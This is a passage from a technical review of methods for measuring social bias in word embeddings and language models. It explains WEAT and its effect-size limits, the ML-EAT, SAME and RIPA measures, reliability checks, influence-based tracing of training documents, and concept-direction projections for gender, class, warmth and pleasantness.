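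The résumé names come from a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers and varied only the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. Caliskan and colleagues present their result on these names as further evidence that implicit bias helps explain the employers' behaviour. This evidence is fairly weak, because the result shows that the names appear near different words on the web, which would probably be true whether or not implicit bias influenced the employers.

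The researchers had to drop some African American names that were too rare in the training text, then removed the same number of European American names at random to keep the sets equal. Dropping the rare names made the test possible but limited it to the more common African American names.

Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the last two columns, and the effect sizes in them are indeed nearly uncorrelated (about −0.1 across the eight tests with both figures). The career test, for example, has the smallest effect in people and the largest in GloVe. Eight tests are too few to establish that no relation exists, but one could not have used the GloVe effect sizes to predict which associations are strongest in people.

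### What the effect size leaves out

The two columns also differ in that WEAT's d has a ceiling. Schröder and colleagues (2024) proved that with the population standard deviation it always lies between −2 and 2. A short calculation shows why. Let $D$ be the gap between the two sets' mean associations and $v$ the average variance within the sets. Each set's mean lies $D/2$ from the overall mean, so the total variance is $v + D^2/4$, and when $D$ is positive

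$$d = \frac{D}{\sqrt{v + D^2/4}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{1 + 4v/D^2}}$$

If all the words within each set have the same association, $v$ is zero and d is 2. Cohen's d, the usual effect size in psychology, divides by the spread within the groups, so it has no upper limit. By that formula (again with population standard deviations), the four job titles would score about 4.5 instead of 1.83. The usual labels for Cohen's d, such as "large" for 0.8 and above, therefore don't apply to WEAT.

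In the formula, d depends only on the ratio of $v$ to $D^2$. If every association shrank to a thousandth of its size, "engineer" would score 0.0006 and "nurse" −0.0006, but d would still be 1.83. The p-value would not change either, because the six splits would keep their order. The test can therefore give a high d and a low p even when the association is too weak to affect anything the vectors are used for.

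Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, tested the extreme case of this by using a single word in each set. With no spread within the sets, d can only be 2 or −2. When they compared "dog" with "cat", the test statistic was 0.063 with "masculine" and "feminine" as attributes and 0.001 with "womanly" and "manly", but d was 2 both times. They could also reverse the result by changing the attribute words. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" with "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female with "woman" and "man".

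These results were presented as highly significant, with p-values of 0.0, but the p-values are 0.0 only because they were calculated with ">" rather than "≥". Two target words can be split in only two ways, so "≥" would give a p-value of 0.5, which is too high to report as significant. Larger sets make it much harder to get a desired result by choosing the words, but the test remains insensitive to the size of the differences in association.

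Their other objection concerns word frequency. If vectors reproduced the statistics of the text perfectly, a vector's length would depend on how frequent its word is, and cosine similarity divides by length. They prove that under these idealised conditions, a word biased towards neither of two attribute words gets an association of exactly zero only if the attribute words are equally common. This supports the advice to balance word sets.

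Adding the same amount to every association does not change d either. With 0.7 added to each job title, even "nurse" would lean male, at 0.10, and d would still be 1.83. A high score on the career test could therefore mean that male names lean towards career and female names towards family, as most people would assume. It could also mean that both lean towards family, female names more strongly, or that only one of the two leans at all.

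### Three levels instead of one

Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, wanted a test that tells these situations apart. Social scientists were by then using WEAT on material such as fifty years of song lyrics and Indian divorce proceedings, and other researchers had adapted it to sentences, images and recorded speech. Their multilevel test reports three kinds of result:

1. Level 1 is the ordinary d.
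2. Level 2 gives each target set an effect size of its own, without reference to the other target set.
3. Level 3 gives the average cosine, and its standard deviation, for each of the four combinations of a target set with an attribute set.

For Level 2, take a target set $T$ and let $u(T, a)$ be the average cosine of the attribute word $a$ with all the words in $T$. Then

$$d_T = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\, u(T, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\, u(T, b)}{\operatorname{sd}_{x \in A \cup B}\, u(T, x)}$$

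The permutation test at this level shuffles the attribute words. Each of the two target sets can be significantly associated with A, with B or with neither, so there are nine possible patterns. Wolfe and colleagues found five of these patterns when they repeated the ten original tests. The table shows eight of the tests, with asterisks marking significant effects.

| Target sets X / Y | Attribute sets A / B | Level 1 | X alone | Y alone |
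|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.50* | 0.60* | −0.69* |
| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.53* | 1.15* | −0.59* |
| European / African American names (32 each) | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.40* | 0.46 | −0.31 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 1.81* | 0.31 | −1.39* |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female | 1.05* | 0.38 | −0.33 |
| Science / arts | Male / female | 1.23* | 0.83* | −0.05 |
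| Mental / physical disease | Temporary / permanent | 1.38* | −0.65 | −1.20* |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.21* | 1.09* | 0.94* |

Only the first two tests show X leaning one way and Y the other, which is the pattern readers tend to assume. The career effect comes mostly from female names, whose average cosine is 0.23 with family words and 0.09 with career words. Male names are almost equally close to both (0.16 with family words and 0.18 with career words). Old people's names lean towards pleasant words, but less than young people's names do. Mental disease leans towards "permanent", though not significantly, so the original result is not evidence that people write about it as temporary.

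Level 3 also shows how small the underlying differences can be. Mathematics words have an average cosine of 0.10 with male words and 0.09 with female words, while arts words average 0.23 and 0.24. Together, these two differences of 0.01 produce an effect size above 1. For the African American names, the average cosine with every attribute set lies between −0.01 and 0.02. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that the training text contained too little about people with these names for their vectors to show strong associations. If so, the original racial result partly reflects who appears in the text, and "African American names are unpleasant in GloVe" is a poor summary of it.

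The same measurements can change how a historical trend is interpreted. On vectors trained on books from each decade since the 1810s, the ordinary d for mathematics, arts and gender fell to 0.07 around 1960 and then rose to 1.25 in the 1990s, a level last seen in the 1920s. At Level 2, the earlier effect came mainly from a strong association of the arts with women, which stopped being significant in the 1940s. In the 1990s, mathematics leaned slightly male (0.38) and the arts slightly female (−0.18), but neither effect was significant, so describing the rise in d as the return of the old stereotype would be misleading.

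Wolfe and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same vector space, by comparing photographs of white and Black people with pleasant and unpleasant words. With the bare words, d was 1.05, meaning that the photographs of white people leaned more towards the pleasant words than those of Black people did. When they put the words into a prompt, the direction reversed and d became −1.20. Both groups of photographs were closer to the unpleasant words each time, and the average cosines all stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

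However, Level 2's zero point depends on the attribute lists, a weakness that Level 1 avoids. If family words are closer than career words to first names of any kind, perhaps because people mention relatives by name, both sets of names will shift towards family. Level 1 cancels this shift by subtracting one set from the other, but Level 2 counts it in full. This could partly explain the finding that male names lean towards neither career nor family. The individual effects are best read alongside d, because the neutral point is somewhat uncertain.

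### Comparing scores between models

Researchers often use WEAT to decide which of two models is more biased, or whether an attempt to remove bias has worked. For these comparisons, a given score has to indicate the same amount of bias in both models, so detecting an association is not enough.

The raw association $s(w, A, B)$ fails this requirement. Let $\hat a$ be the average of the vectors in A after scaling each to length 1, and $\hat b$ the same for B. Schröder and colleagues (2024) show that

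$$s(w, A, B) = \cos(w, \hat a - \hat b) \cdot \lVert \hat a - \hat b \rVert$$

The second factor is the distance between the two attribute sets. It does not depend on the target word, and it limits how large any word's association can be. If one model places male and female words far apart and another places them close together, the first can produce larger associations for every job title. Schröder and colleagues report distances from 0.198 to 5.206 across ten language models. The upper figure can't be right for this formula, since two averages of vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. The vectors were evidently not all scaled to length 1 before the calculation, so the figures are a poor guide to how much the limit varies in practice, although the limit itself still follows from the formula.

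The effect size d has the same limits in every model, but it can fall even if the gap between the sets has grown. The formula with $v$ and $D$ shows that this can happen when the words within a set become more varied. Schröder and colleagues found this in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, when they scored two selections of stereotypically male and female job titles. The two groups were clearly apart in the smaller selection and not quite separable in the larger one, yet the smaller selection had the lower effect size.

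Large differences between scores were still informative. In an early GPT model, the male and female job titles overlapped heavily, and the effect size d was low. Schröder and colleagues conclude that WEAT can confirm a bias but can't measure how large it is.

Schröder and colleagues' more general complaint is that d can be zero even when individual words are biased. For example, if we regroup the four job titles so that "engineer" and "nurse" are in one set and "manager" and "teacher" are in the other, d is only −0.26, although the vectors are unchanged. This can mislead anyone who takes a low score to mean that the embeddings are unbiased. It is less clearly a fault in the test, which was built to check one particular division of the words. Schröder and colleagues also define a set of words as biased if even one word is not exactly equally close to both groups, and practically every real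 embedding would be biased by that definition.

#### SAME

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, proposed a replacement called SAME, for "Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings". It divides each association by the distance between the attribute sets, which leaves only the cosine, and then averages the absolute values over a single set of target words $W$:

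$$\text{SAME}(W) = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{w \in W} \left| \cos(w, \hat a - \hat b) \right|$$

The four job titles have cosines of 0.42, 0.26, −0.09 and −0.42, so their SAME score is 0.30. Grouping the titles differently doesn't change the score, but dividing every cosine by 1,000 would divide the score by 1,000 too. Two companion scores describe the form of the bias. Skew is the mean of the signed cosines, here 0.04, and shows whether the words lean one way overall. The stereotype score is their standard deviation, here 0.33, and shows how much the words differ from each other.

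Schröder and colleagues (2022) tested these scores against a known answer by training 330 copies of BERT to fill in missing pronouns in sentences about 258 occupations, such as "the nurse enjoyed his lunch". They set the probability of a male pronoun for each occupation at random, around averages from 25% to 75%. They then compared each score with the pronouns that the trained model filled in.

For single words, WEAT's association and SAME do equally well within any one model because they differ only by a constant factor. Each explained about 40% of the variation on average, and much less in some models. For whole lists, SAME tracked the models' overall bias better than d, and the stereotype score tracked it better than either. When the researchers scored random halves of the occupation list, d changed by about 4% of its possible range on average and SAME by 0.16%.

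These comparisons probably make SAME look better than it should. To compute d, Schröder and colleagues divided the occupations according to real-world stereotypes, but they had assigned the pronouns at random, so WEAT was testing for a pattern that the training had not created. In the comparison of half-lists, any change in SAME will look tiny as a share of its full range, because cosines in high-dimensional spaces cluster near zero and SAME normally uses only a small part of that range.

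SAME also ignores the direction of bias, so a model that had learned the reverse of every stereotype would get the same score as one that had learned the stereotypes. A researcher would have to look at the signed cosines to tell them apart. SAME scores also may not be fully comparable between models. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues, 2019) studied an older score that also averages absolute cosines with a gender direction. That score fell steadily as the vectors gained dimensions, even with the same training text, and so did the similarity of random pairs of words. In some cases the number of dimensions even changed which of two collections of text looked more biased. A lower SAME score could likewise mean only that a model's vectors have more dimensions.

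### Does the test give the same answer twice?

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same text produce different vectors. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, measured how much this and other arbitrary choices affect gender scores. They trained word2vec and GloVe on two Reddit forums, AskScience and AskHistorians, and on a collection of Wikipedia articles, with 32 random starts for each combination. Then they scored words against 23 gender pairs such as "father" and "mother", using three scoring rules:

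- the difference between the word's cosines with the two gender words, which is WEAT's association with one word in each attribute set
- the position of the word's vector along the line from one gender word to the other, which takes the vector's length into account
- the number of male-leaning words minus the number of female-leaning words among its 100 nearest neighbours, divided by 100

The random start had little effect on the scores. Du and colleagues measured agreement between runs with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if every run gives the same scores, and it was above 0.6 for most words and gender pairs. Rare words were less reliable. With word2vec on the Wikipedia text, only 0.1% of the full vocabulary fell below 0.5, but that was about ten times the share among 10,000 common words. Singular pairs such as "boy" and "girl" were more reliable than their plurals, which is another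 reason not to count plurals as full additions to a short list.

Agreement between the scoring rules was generally low, even though their scores for words correlated at between 0.84 and 0.92. This is probably because the rules rank words in much the same order when scores are averaged over all 23 gender pairs, but differ on which pairs make a particular word look more male. The choice of rule therefore matters less to a researcher who uses many pairs and needs only the ranking than to one who relies on a single word's score from a single pair. The embedding method alone accounted for 43% of the variation in how well the rules agreed, while frequency and other properties of the words accounted for about 6%.

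Du and colleagues also checked whether each of Caliskan's word lists is consistent, meaning that its words' gender scores rise and fall together across the gender pairs. Most lists passed, with a Cronbach's alpha (a standard measure of this consistency) of at least 0.7, but the result depended on the text. The mathematics list was consistent on AskScience but often inconsistent on AskHistorians, where people presumably mention "algebra" and "geometry" for other reasons.

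None of this tests d itself, which could be less stable than the associations it combines. When Brunet and colleagues trained GloVe repeatedly on twenty years of New York Times articles, d for the science and arts test averaged 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs. On the much smaller Simple English Wikipedia, d for the instruments and weapons test averaged 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.21, so its sign could change from one run to the next. Anyone comparing two models from one training run each should expect d to differ by 0.1 or 0.2 by chance alone.

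### Tracing a score to its sources

Brunet and colleagues wanted to know which documents a score comes from. The obvious method is to delete a document, retrain the model and see how d changes. Nobody could do this for every article in a newspaper archive, and the effect of one article would be lost in the variation between runs anyway. They found a shortcut that works because GloVe's table of co-occurrence counts is the sum of the tables for the individual documents:

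1. Train GloVe once on all the documents.
2. Subtract one document's counts from the table.
3. Estimate how the vectors of the test words would move in response, using a mathematical approximation called an influence function and holding the rest of the model fixed.
4. Recompute d with the shifted vectors. The original d minus the new one is the document's contribution.
5. Repeat for every document.

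To check the estimates, they removed whole groups of documents and retrained. The predicted and actual changes agreed almost perfectly ($r^2$ of at least 0.985), although the method underestimated changes large enough to reverse the effect.

Most documents barely affected the test scores, but a few affected them a great deal. Removing the 1,000 New York Times articles that raised the science and arts score most, or 0.07% of the total, reversed it. Removing the top 10,000, still less than 1%, also cut the effect in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11, although the researchers had chosen the articles using GloVe. The vectors did no worse on a standard word analogy test.

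The influential articles mostly changed the score in the direction their content would suggest. Those that raised it included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. Those that lowered it included interviews with female doctors and scientists, and an article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy. One exception was a guide to events on Long Island, which raised the score even though it announced an astronomy event by a group for women in science. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words on the test's lists, only synonyms, so a researcher who searched the archive for the listed words would have missed them.

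A disproportionate number of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", each the rarest word in its set. Brunet and colleagues found that the rarer a test word was, the more its position shifted when they removed documents ($r^2$ of 0.83 with the logarithm of frequency). A rare word counts as much as a common one in WEAT's averages, but far fewer sentences determine its vector. A handful of articles can therefore change the overall score, and a developer could delete them to help a model pass the test.

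The pruning changed more than the test score. Brunet and colleagues also measured where the science and arts words fell on a line between male and female words, and the words shifted in the expected directions. But that check used the same word lists, so it can't show whether other science words lost their male associations too. A researcher can check how much her own result depends on particular words, without using influence functions, by leaving out each word in turn and recomputing d. If the career effect disappears without "executive", the result is only weak evidence about careers in general.

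## Scoring words along a concept direction

WEAT scores four sets of words as groups. Other methods score words individually and require only the words that define the concept. They use one or more opposed pairs, such as "he" and "she", to define a direction through the vector space, then measure how far any other word lies along it. A researcher can score a whole vocabulary this way, including words that nobody suspected of carrying a stereotype.

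### From a pair of words to a direction

Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" removes most of what the two words have in common, such as being singular pronouns. The result points from "she" towards "he". Dividing it by its own length gives a direction $g$ of length 1, and a word's score is its projection onto $g$, meaning how far its vector extends that way. For a pair $x$ and $y$ and a word $w$:

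$$g = \frac{x - y}{\lVert x - y \rVert}, \qquad \text{score}(w) = w \cdot g$$

Suppose again that all vectors have length 1 and lie in a plane, with "he" at 0 degrees, "she" at 90 and "engineer" at 20. Then "he" minus "she" is (1, −1), which has length 1.41. The vector for "engineer" is (0.94, 0.34), so its score is (0.94 − 0.34) / 1.41, or about 0.42. A word at 45 degrees scores 0, and "nurse" at 70 degrees scores −0.42.

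The numerator, 0.60, is the difference between the cosines of "engineer" with "he" and with "she", which is also the word's association in WEAT. With one pair of unit vectors, $x$ and $y$, the projection of any word vector of length 1 is its WEAT association divided by the distance between $x$ and $y$. This is a simple case of the formula from Schröder and colleagues. Because that distance is the same for all words, the two methods rank them identically, and either score gives the same WEAT effect size. This remains true with several pairs if the researcher scales every vector to length 1 and averages the differences. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so with this method it doesn't matter which male word is paired with which female word.

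The cosine difference and the projection are not proportional across models or word pairs, because the distance between the paired words' vectors changes. If "he" and "she" were 10 degrees apart, the distance between their unit-length vectors would be 0.17, and a cosine difference of 0.05 would become a projection of 0.29. The two scores also stop being proportional if the vectors keep their original lengths, or if the researcher combines the pairs in some way other than averaging.

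### Combining several pairs

The usual alternative to averaging is principal component analysis, which looks for the direction that accounts for as much as possible of a set of vectors. Given the differences $d_1, \dots, d_n$ from $n$ word pairs, the first principal component is the unit vector $g$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (g \cdot d_i)^2$$

If two pairs give differences of length 1 at 0 degrees and a third gives one at 90 degrees, the average points to 27 degrees, while the first principal component points to 0 degrees and is unaffected by the third pair. The component depends on squared projections, so reversing a pair doesn't change it, though it would weaken the average. For the same reason, the researcher has to choose which end of the component is positive. Many programs subtract the mean of the data first. Here the mean difference is roughly the gender direction, so subtracting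 it would remove the direction the analysis is meant to find.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) combined ten pairs this way in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They expected the differences not to be parallel, partly because words have other uses ("man" is also an exclamation, and "grandfather" is also a verb for exempting something from a new rule). But the first component accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. For ten random vectors in 300 dimensions, each component would account for roughly a tenth.

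The researchers also tested each pair against words from American crowd workers, who listed words associated with men or women, either by definition or by stereotype. The researchers kept 100 words of each kind and counted how many lay closer to the correct member of the pair. For "she" and "he", 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones did. The figures were 75% and 87% for "Mary" and "John", and 84% and 75% for "female" and "male". All ten pairs evidently capture gender, but they differ in how much they reflect definition versus stereotype.

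### Occupations and analogies

For occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues used the single pair "she" and "he", because both words are frequent and have few other meanings. The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, while those furthest towards "he" included maestro, skipper, philosopher and captain. Ten crowd workers rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, and their ratings correlated only moderately with the projections (rank correlation 0.51). The projections correlated much more strongly with those from GloVe vectors trained on web pages (0.81), so the method was measuring something stable that only partly matched the workers' judgments.

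Counts of neighbouring words could be misleading about a word's gender association. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention a nurse's sex mostly when it is unexpected. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to "female" than to "male", because training also uses the many other contexts that words share.

They summarised a whole embedding by averaging the absolute cosine between the gender direction and each of 327 occupation words. The average was 0.08, which they took to confirm that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But vectors pointing in random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05, so the occupations with the most extreme scores are better evidence of a gender component than this average.

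The analogies made the study famous. Word vectors can solve puzzles such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" by arithmetic, and the same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". To find such cases systematically, the researchers searched for pairs of words $x$ and $y$ with a high value of

$$\cos(\text{she} - \text{he},\; x - y)$$

They kept only pairs whose vectors were at most 60 degrees apart, so that the two words were related in meaning. They then showed 150 analogies to crowd workers. At least half the workers rated 72 of them as appropriate, such as queen and king, and 29 as stereotyped, such as nurse and surgeon. The search picks out the most gendered pairs, so these shares describe the extremes of the vocabulary. It also can't pair a word with itself, so "nurse" always gets some other word as its male counterpart, even if "nurse"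 would be the sensible answer for both sexes.

A direction can also carry gender when neither of its words does. On the line from "football" to "softball", "receptionist" was among the words nearest the softball end. To estimate how much of the similarity between two such words comes from gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from both and measured the similarity again:

$$\text{gender share}(w, v) = \frac{\cos(w, v) - \cos(w_\perp, v_\perp)}{\cos(w, v)}$$

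where $w_\perp$ and $v_\perp$ are the vectors without that component. The share was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball" and −1% for "pitcher" and "softball". A large share of a weak similarity can still be a small effect, so the percentage needs the original cosine beside it.

### Keeping the lengths of the vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues first scaled every vector to length 1, as most researchers do. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this is a mistake because a vector's length carries information about how frequent the word is. They criticize WEAT for the same reason.

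For example, let $w$ be (1, 0), $x$ be (1, 1) and $y$ be (1, 2). The dot products of $w$ with $x$ and $y$ are both 1, so in the idealised theory $w$ is equally associated with both. Yet the cosines are 0.71 and 0.45, only because $y$ is longer. Scaling $x$ and $y$ to length 1 before subtracting them doesn't help, because $w$ scores 0.81 on the resulting direction. Subtracting the original vectors gives (0, −1), on which $w$ correctly scores 0. Real pairs rarely differ this much in length, so the error is usually smaller.

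Their replacement is the relational inner product association, or RIPA. It projects the unscaled vector of a word onto the first principal component of the unscaled differences. With a single pair, and with word2vec's skip-gram vectors, its meaning follows in a few steps:

1. Training makes the dot product of a word's vector with a neighbour's context vector approximate the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict, minus a constant.
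2. Subtracting this quantity for $y$ from the one for $x$ cancels the constant and the overall frequency of $w$. What remains is the logarithm of $p(w \mid x) / p(w \mid y)$, the probability of finding $w$ near $x$ relative to that of finding it near $y$.
3. If the context vectors are the word vectors multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, the same result holds for word vectors alone, which gives

$$\text{RIPA}(w) = \frac{1}{\lambda \lVert x - y \rVert} \, \log \frac{p(w \mid x)}{p(w \mid y)}$$

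If "engineer" is twice as likely near "he" as near "she", the logarithm of the ratio is 0.69. If it is equally likely near both, the score is 0 however common "he" is. The derivation assumes that the vectors reproduce the text's statistics perfectly, which they never quite do, and it applies only to methods like word2vec and GloVe. RIPA also has no significance test. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the risk of a chance association depends on how often the words occurred together, and the vectors alone don't contain those counts.

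They could compute a corresponding score from the text, which let them test whether training exaggerates associations. Using vectors trained on Wikipedia, they averaged scores over ten gender pairs and compared three groups of words. The 164 words that are gendered by definition or otherwise appropriately, such as "queen", had an average strength of 0.23 in the text and 0.52in the vectors. The average rose from 0.25 to 0.45 for 68 stereotyped words, but barely changed for 200 neutral words, from 0.13 to 0.12. "Nurse" scored 0.19 towards female in the text and 1.05 in the vectors. They attribute the increase to shared contexts, which can place "nurse" closer to "she" than their direct co-occurrences would justify.

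The size of the increase is uncertain because the comparison relies on estimated constants. The contrast with neutral words is more reliable because the same constants applied to them. However, the stereotyped words came from analogy lists that Bolukbasi and colleagues had made by searching word2vec vectors for gendered pairs. Words chosen because they are gendered in one set of vectors will probably look more gendered in another set from the same algorithm than they do in the text, which could explain some of the increase.

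The choice of word pair can affect a word's score, because difference vectors often vary from pair to pair. Ethayarajh and colleagues claim that the choice hardly matters, so that "king" and "queen" would serve as well as "man" and "woman", but this follows only if the pairs have nearly the same difference vector. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) computes RIPA for every pair in its lists and reports the lowest, median and highest score for each word, across ten embeddings from each training method.

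### Class, character and pleasantness

The method works the same way for any concept with two opposed ends. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) built directions for gender, class and race by averaging the vector differences between pairs such as "man" and "woman", "rich" and "poor", and "black" and "white". In Google News vectors, softball and tennis were on the feminine side, boxing and baseball were on the masculine side, and soccer was near the middle. They compared such projections with a survey in which 398 Americans rated 59 items, from steak to first names, on scales from 0 to 100. They concluded that the directions reflect widely shared associations. As sociologists, they did not want to remove the biases they found, because they wanted to study them.

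Kozlowski and colleagues also measured the angles between directions. If class and gender are unrelated in a body of text, their directions should be about 90 degrees apart. A smaller or larger angle suggests that the two concepts are associated. Two random directions in 300 dimensions are typically within a few degrees of 90, so fairly small departures can be meaningful, although real word vectors are less evenly spread than random ones.

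The ends of the line can also be words for a physical property, such as "small" and "large" for ranking animals. *Semantic projection* (2018) treats projection as a general way to recover what people know about objects. The main advantage of projection is that researchers can define new scales on an existing embedding without deciding in advance which properties the vector space should contain.

#### Warmth and competence

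Psychologists have found that people judge social groups largely by warmth and competence, and that they stereotype women as warmer and men as more competent. Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, looked for this pattern in twelve contextual models. To get a direction for each trait, they averaged each word's vectors over example sentences, averaged the words at each end of the scale, and subtracted the low end from the high end. The two directions can overlap because warm and competent are both compliments. The researchers therefore solved for the combination of the two directions that best reproduces a word's vector, instead of projecting onto each separately.

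In most models, a set of 100 female names scored higher on warmth than a set of 100 male names, and the male names scored higher on competence. The exceptions were GPT-Neo, in which the female names scored higher on both, and OLMo, in which the difference in competence was not significant.

The study's most useful test scored dictionary words that had not been used to build the directions. A positive score counted as a prediction of "warm" or "competent", and a negative one as the opposite. OLMo was right for 83% of the warmth words and 84% of the competence words. The small GPT-Neo model was right for only 33% of the competence words, worse than guessing. When the researchers used the average score instead of zero as the dividing line, its accuracy rose to 71%. The direction was sound, but nearly all the words had scores on the same side of zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a similar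 problem in word2vec, where "male" fell on the female side of their gender direction, though not as far as "female" did. It is therefore safer to compare two words' scores than to interpret whether either score is above zero.

High accuracy can mislead as well. On a scale for religion, one of Google's Gemma models reached 96%. But about 96% of the test words were on the religious side, so a model that placed every word there would have scored about the same.

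#### Pleasantness

In *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) built a direction for valence, the psychologists' term for pleasantness. They trained a classifier to separate 25 pleasant words from 25 unpleasant ones and used the direction along which it separated them, instead of subtracting averages. In the top layer of a larger GPT-Neo model, projections onto this direction correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of 399 words, compared with 0.56 for a score based on cosines.

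They then scored the pleasantness of the word "person" at the end of phrases that described someone by age, weight, class, religion and eight other traits. Each trait had two options, which gave 4,096 phrases, with each option appearing in half of them. On average across five models, "person" scored as more pleasant after "cisgender" than after "transgender" (an effect size of 0.60), after "affluent" than after "destitute" (0.48), and after "heterosexual" than after "homosexual" (0.42). Results for other traits varied between models. In T5, "person" scored as much more pleasant after "female" than after "male" (0.93), while in three of the other models it scored as slightly more pleasant after "male".

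Many of the p-values were below $10^{-30}$, but they come from thousands of phrases that reuse the same two words. They are strong evidence about "affluent" and "destitute" in this template, but almost no evidence about other words for rich and poor people. The choice of unpleasant words also contributed to the class result, since "poverty" was one of the 25. "Transgender" is about twenty times as frequent as "cisgender" in English books, which may have affected the comparison between those two words.

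In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to four instruction-following models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their valence directions had correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 with human ratings. They scored the valence of "person" in each phrase before and after asking the model to review its understanding of that phrase for stereotypes. The variance of the scores across phrases fell by 73% to 88%, depending on the model, but the effect sizes for some traits grew.

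Zhang and colleagues interpret this growth as amplified bias. But an effect size divides the gap between two groups by the standard deviation of all the scores, so it could also grow because the scores became less spread out. If the variance falls by 80%, the standard deviation falls by 55%. A trait whose gap shrank by only 40% would then have a larger effect size than before, even though the two groups had moved closer together. The raw gaps would show whether the groups moved apart or closer together.

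### Abstract words and men

Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, applied the method on a much larger scale. They scored about 103,000 English words and phrases for gender in twelve models, from word2vec to a recent OpenAI embedding model. They averaged five word pairs (man and woman, him and her, he and she, male and female, boy and girl) and scored each term by its cosine with the average. Then they compared the scores with people's ratings of how concrete or abstract the terms are.

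In all twelve models, more masculine terms tended to be more abstract, with an average correlation of −0.17 between masculinity and concreteness. On a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), the most feminine tenth of terms averaged 3.42 and the most masculine tenth 2.83. The correlation was stronger for phrases (−0.25) than for single words (−0.09), where one model showed a small reversal. Differences in topic don't explain the pattern, because in 33 of 35 topic areas the most abstract third of the words leaned more male than the most concrete third. But abstractness accounts for only about 3% of the variation in gender scores, so it predicts a term's score poorly.

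The study also replicated the result in Dutch, Estonian, Chinese and Persian, and its supplement shows in unusual detail how much depends on the word pairs. These are the correlations between masculinity and concreteness for 23,758 Dutch words:

| Pairs that define the direction | Correlation |
|---|---:|
| Five pairs of words for people, averaged | −0.268 |
| The same without man/woman | −0.339 |
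| The same without boy/girl | −0.148 |
| Ten pairs, averaged | −0.292 |
| Ten pairs, first principal component | −0.215 |
| King/queen alone | −0.332 |
| Son/daughter alone | 0.122 |
| Man/woman alone | 0.239 |
| He/she alone | 0.365 |

With "he" and "she", the result reverses because the Dutch word *zij* means both "she" and "they". The feminine end of that direction includes the words for "we" and "their", so it is hardly a gender direction. "Man" and "woman" are more troubling because they look like the obvious choice. In Dutch, *man* is also an informal form of address, and the masculine end of the direction consists of words for fools and bunglers, while the feminine end has abstract nouns such as "motherhood". The same pair gave a slight reversal in Estonian, but there the reason is that the word for "man" forms part of many occupation names, which are concrete.

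Guilbeault and Desikan conclude that researchers should average several unambiguous word pairs and read the words at both ends of the direction before using it. The Dutch result held when any single pair was removed. For the English pairs, they rely on their earlier work, which found the measure robust to the choice of words.

### What to compare a direction with

A gender direction needs to be compared with directions that have nothing to do with gender, because subtracting one word's embedding from another's gives a direction on which every occupation has a score. Even if the words are "kettle" and "Tuesday", some occupations will score at either end, and people will find explanations for why they do.

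Random vectors, which Bolukbasi and colleagues used, are a lenient comparison because differences between real words have more structure than random numbers. Stricter comparisons use random pairs of real words, or the original pairs with their partners shuffled. Antoniak and Mimno found that some shuffled pairs for social class did better than the intended ones. For the link between men and abstraction, one could build thousands of directions from random sets of five word pairs and count how many have a correlation with concreteness of at least 0.17, positive or negative. Many might, because concreteness probably affects large parts of the vector space. Agreement among twelve models can't replace this comparison, because models trained on similar text would probably also agree about many of the random directions.

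Held-out pairs test whether a direction captures the concept at all. The researcher builds the direction from some word pairs and checks whether it puts others in the right order. Guilbeault and Desikan's main directions correctly ordered all 27 held-out pairs in Dutch, all 20 in Estonian and all 18 in Chinese. Guessing would get about half right. This shows that the directions contain gender, but they could also contain much else, such as formality or age. Pairs like "actor" and "actress" differ so plainly in gender that even a direction that mixed gender with other concepts would order them correctly.

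Some concepts may not fit on a line. Kozlowski and colleagues describe race as multidimensional and use only "black" and "white", though they note that "hispanic" and "white" would give another meaningful direction. Three groups generally need a plane, and each further group can add a dimension. *Semantic projection* raises the same issue for properties with several separate values, such as an animal's number of legs. It also raises the possibility that some human knowledge requires operations other than projection onto a line.

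Even binary gender may need more than one direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that removing the difference between "man" and "woman" from every vector may not remove the difference between "policeman" and "policewoman", which may point in another direction. They suggest that this is why other researchers could still group words by gender after a gender direction had been removed. A word can therefore score zero on one direction and still have a strong gender association along another.

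## Obtaining word vectors from models that read context

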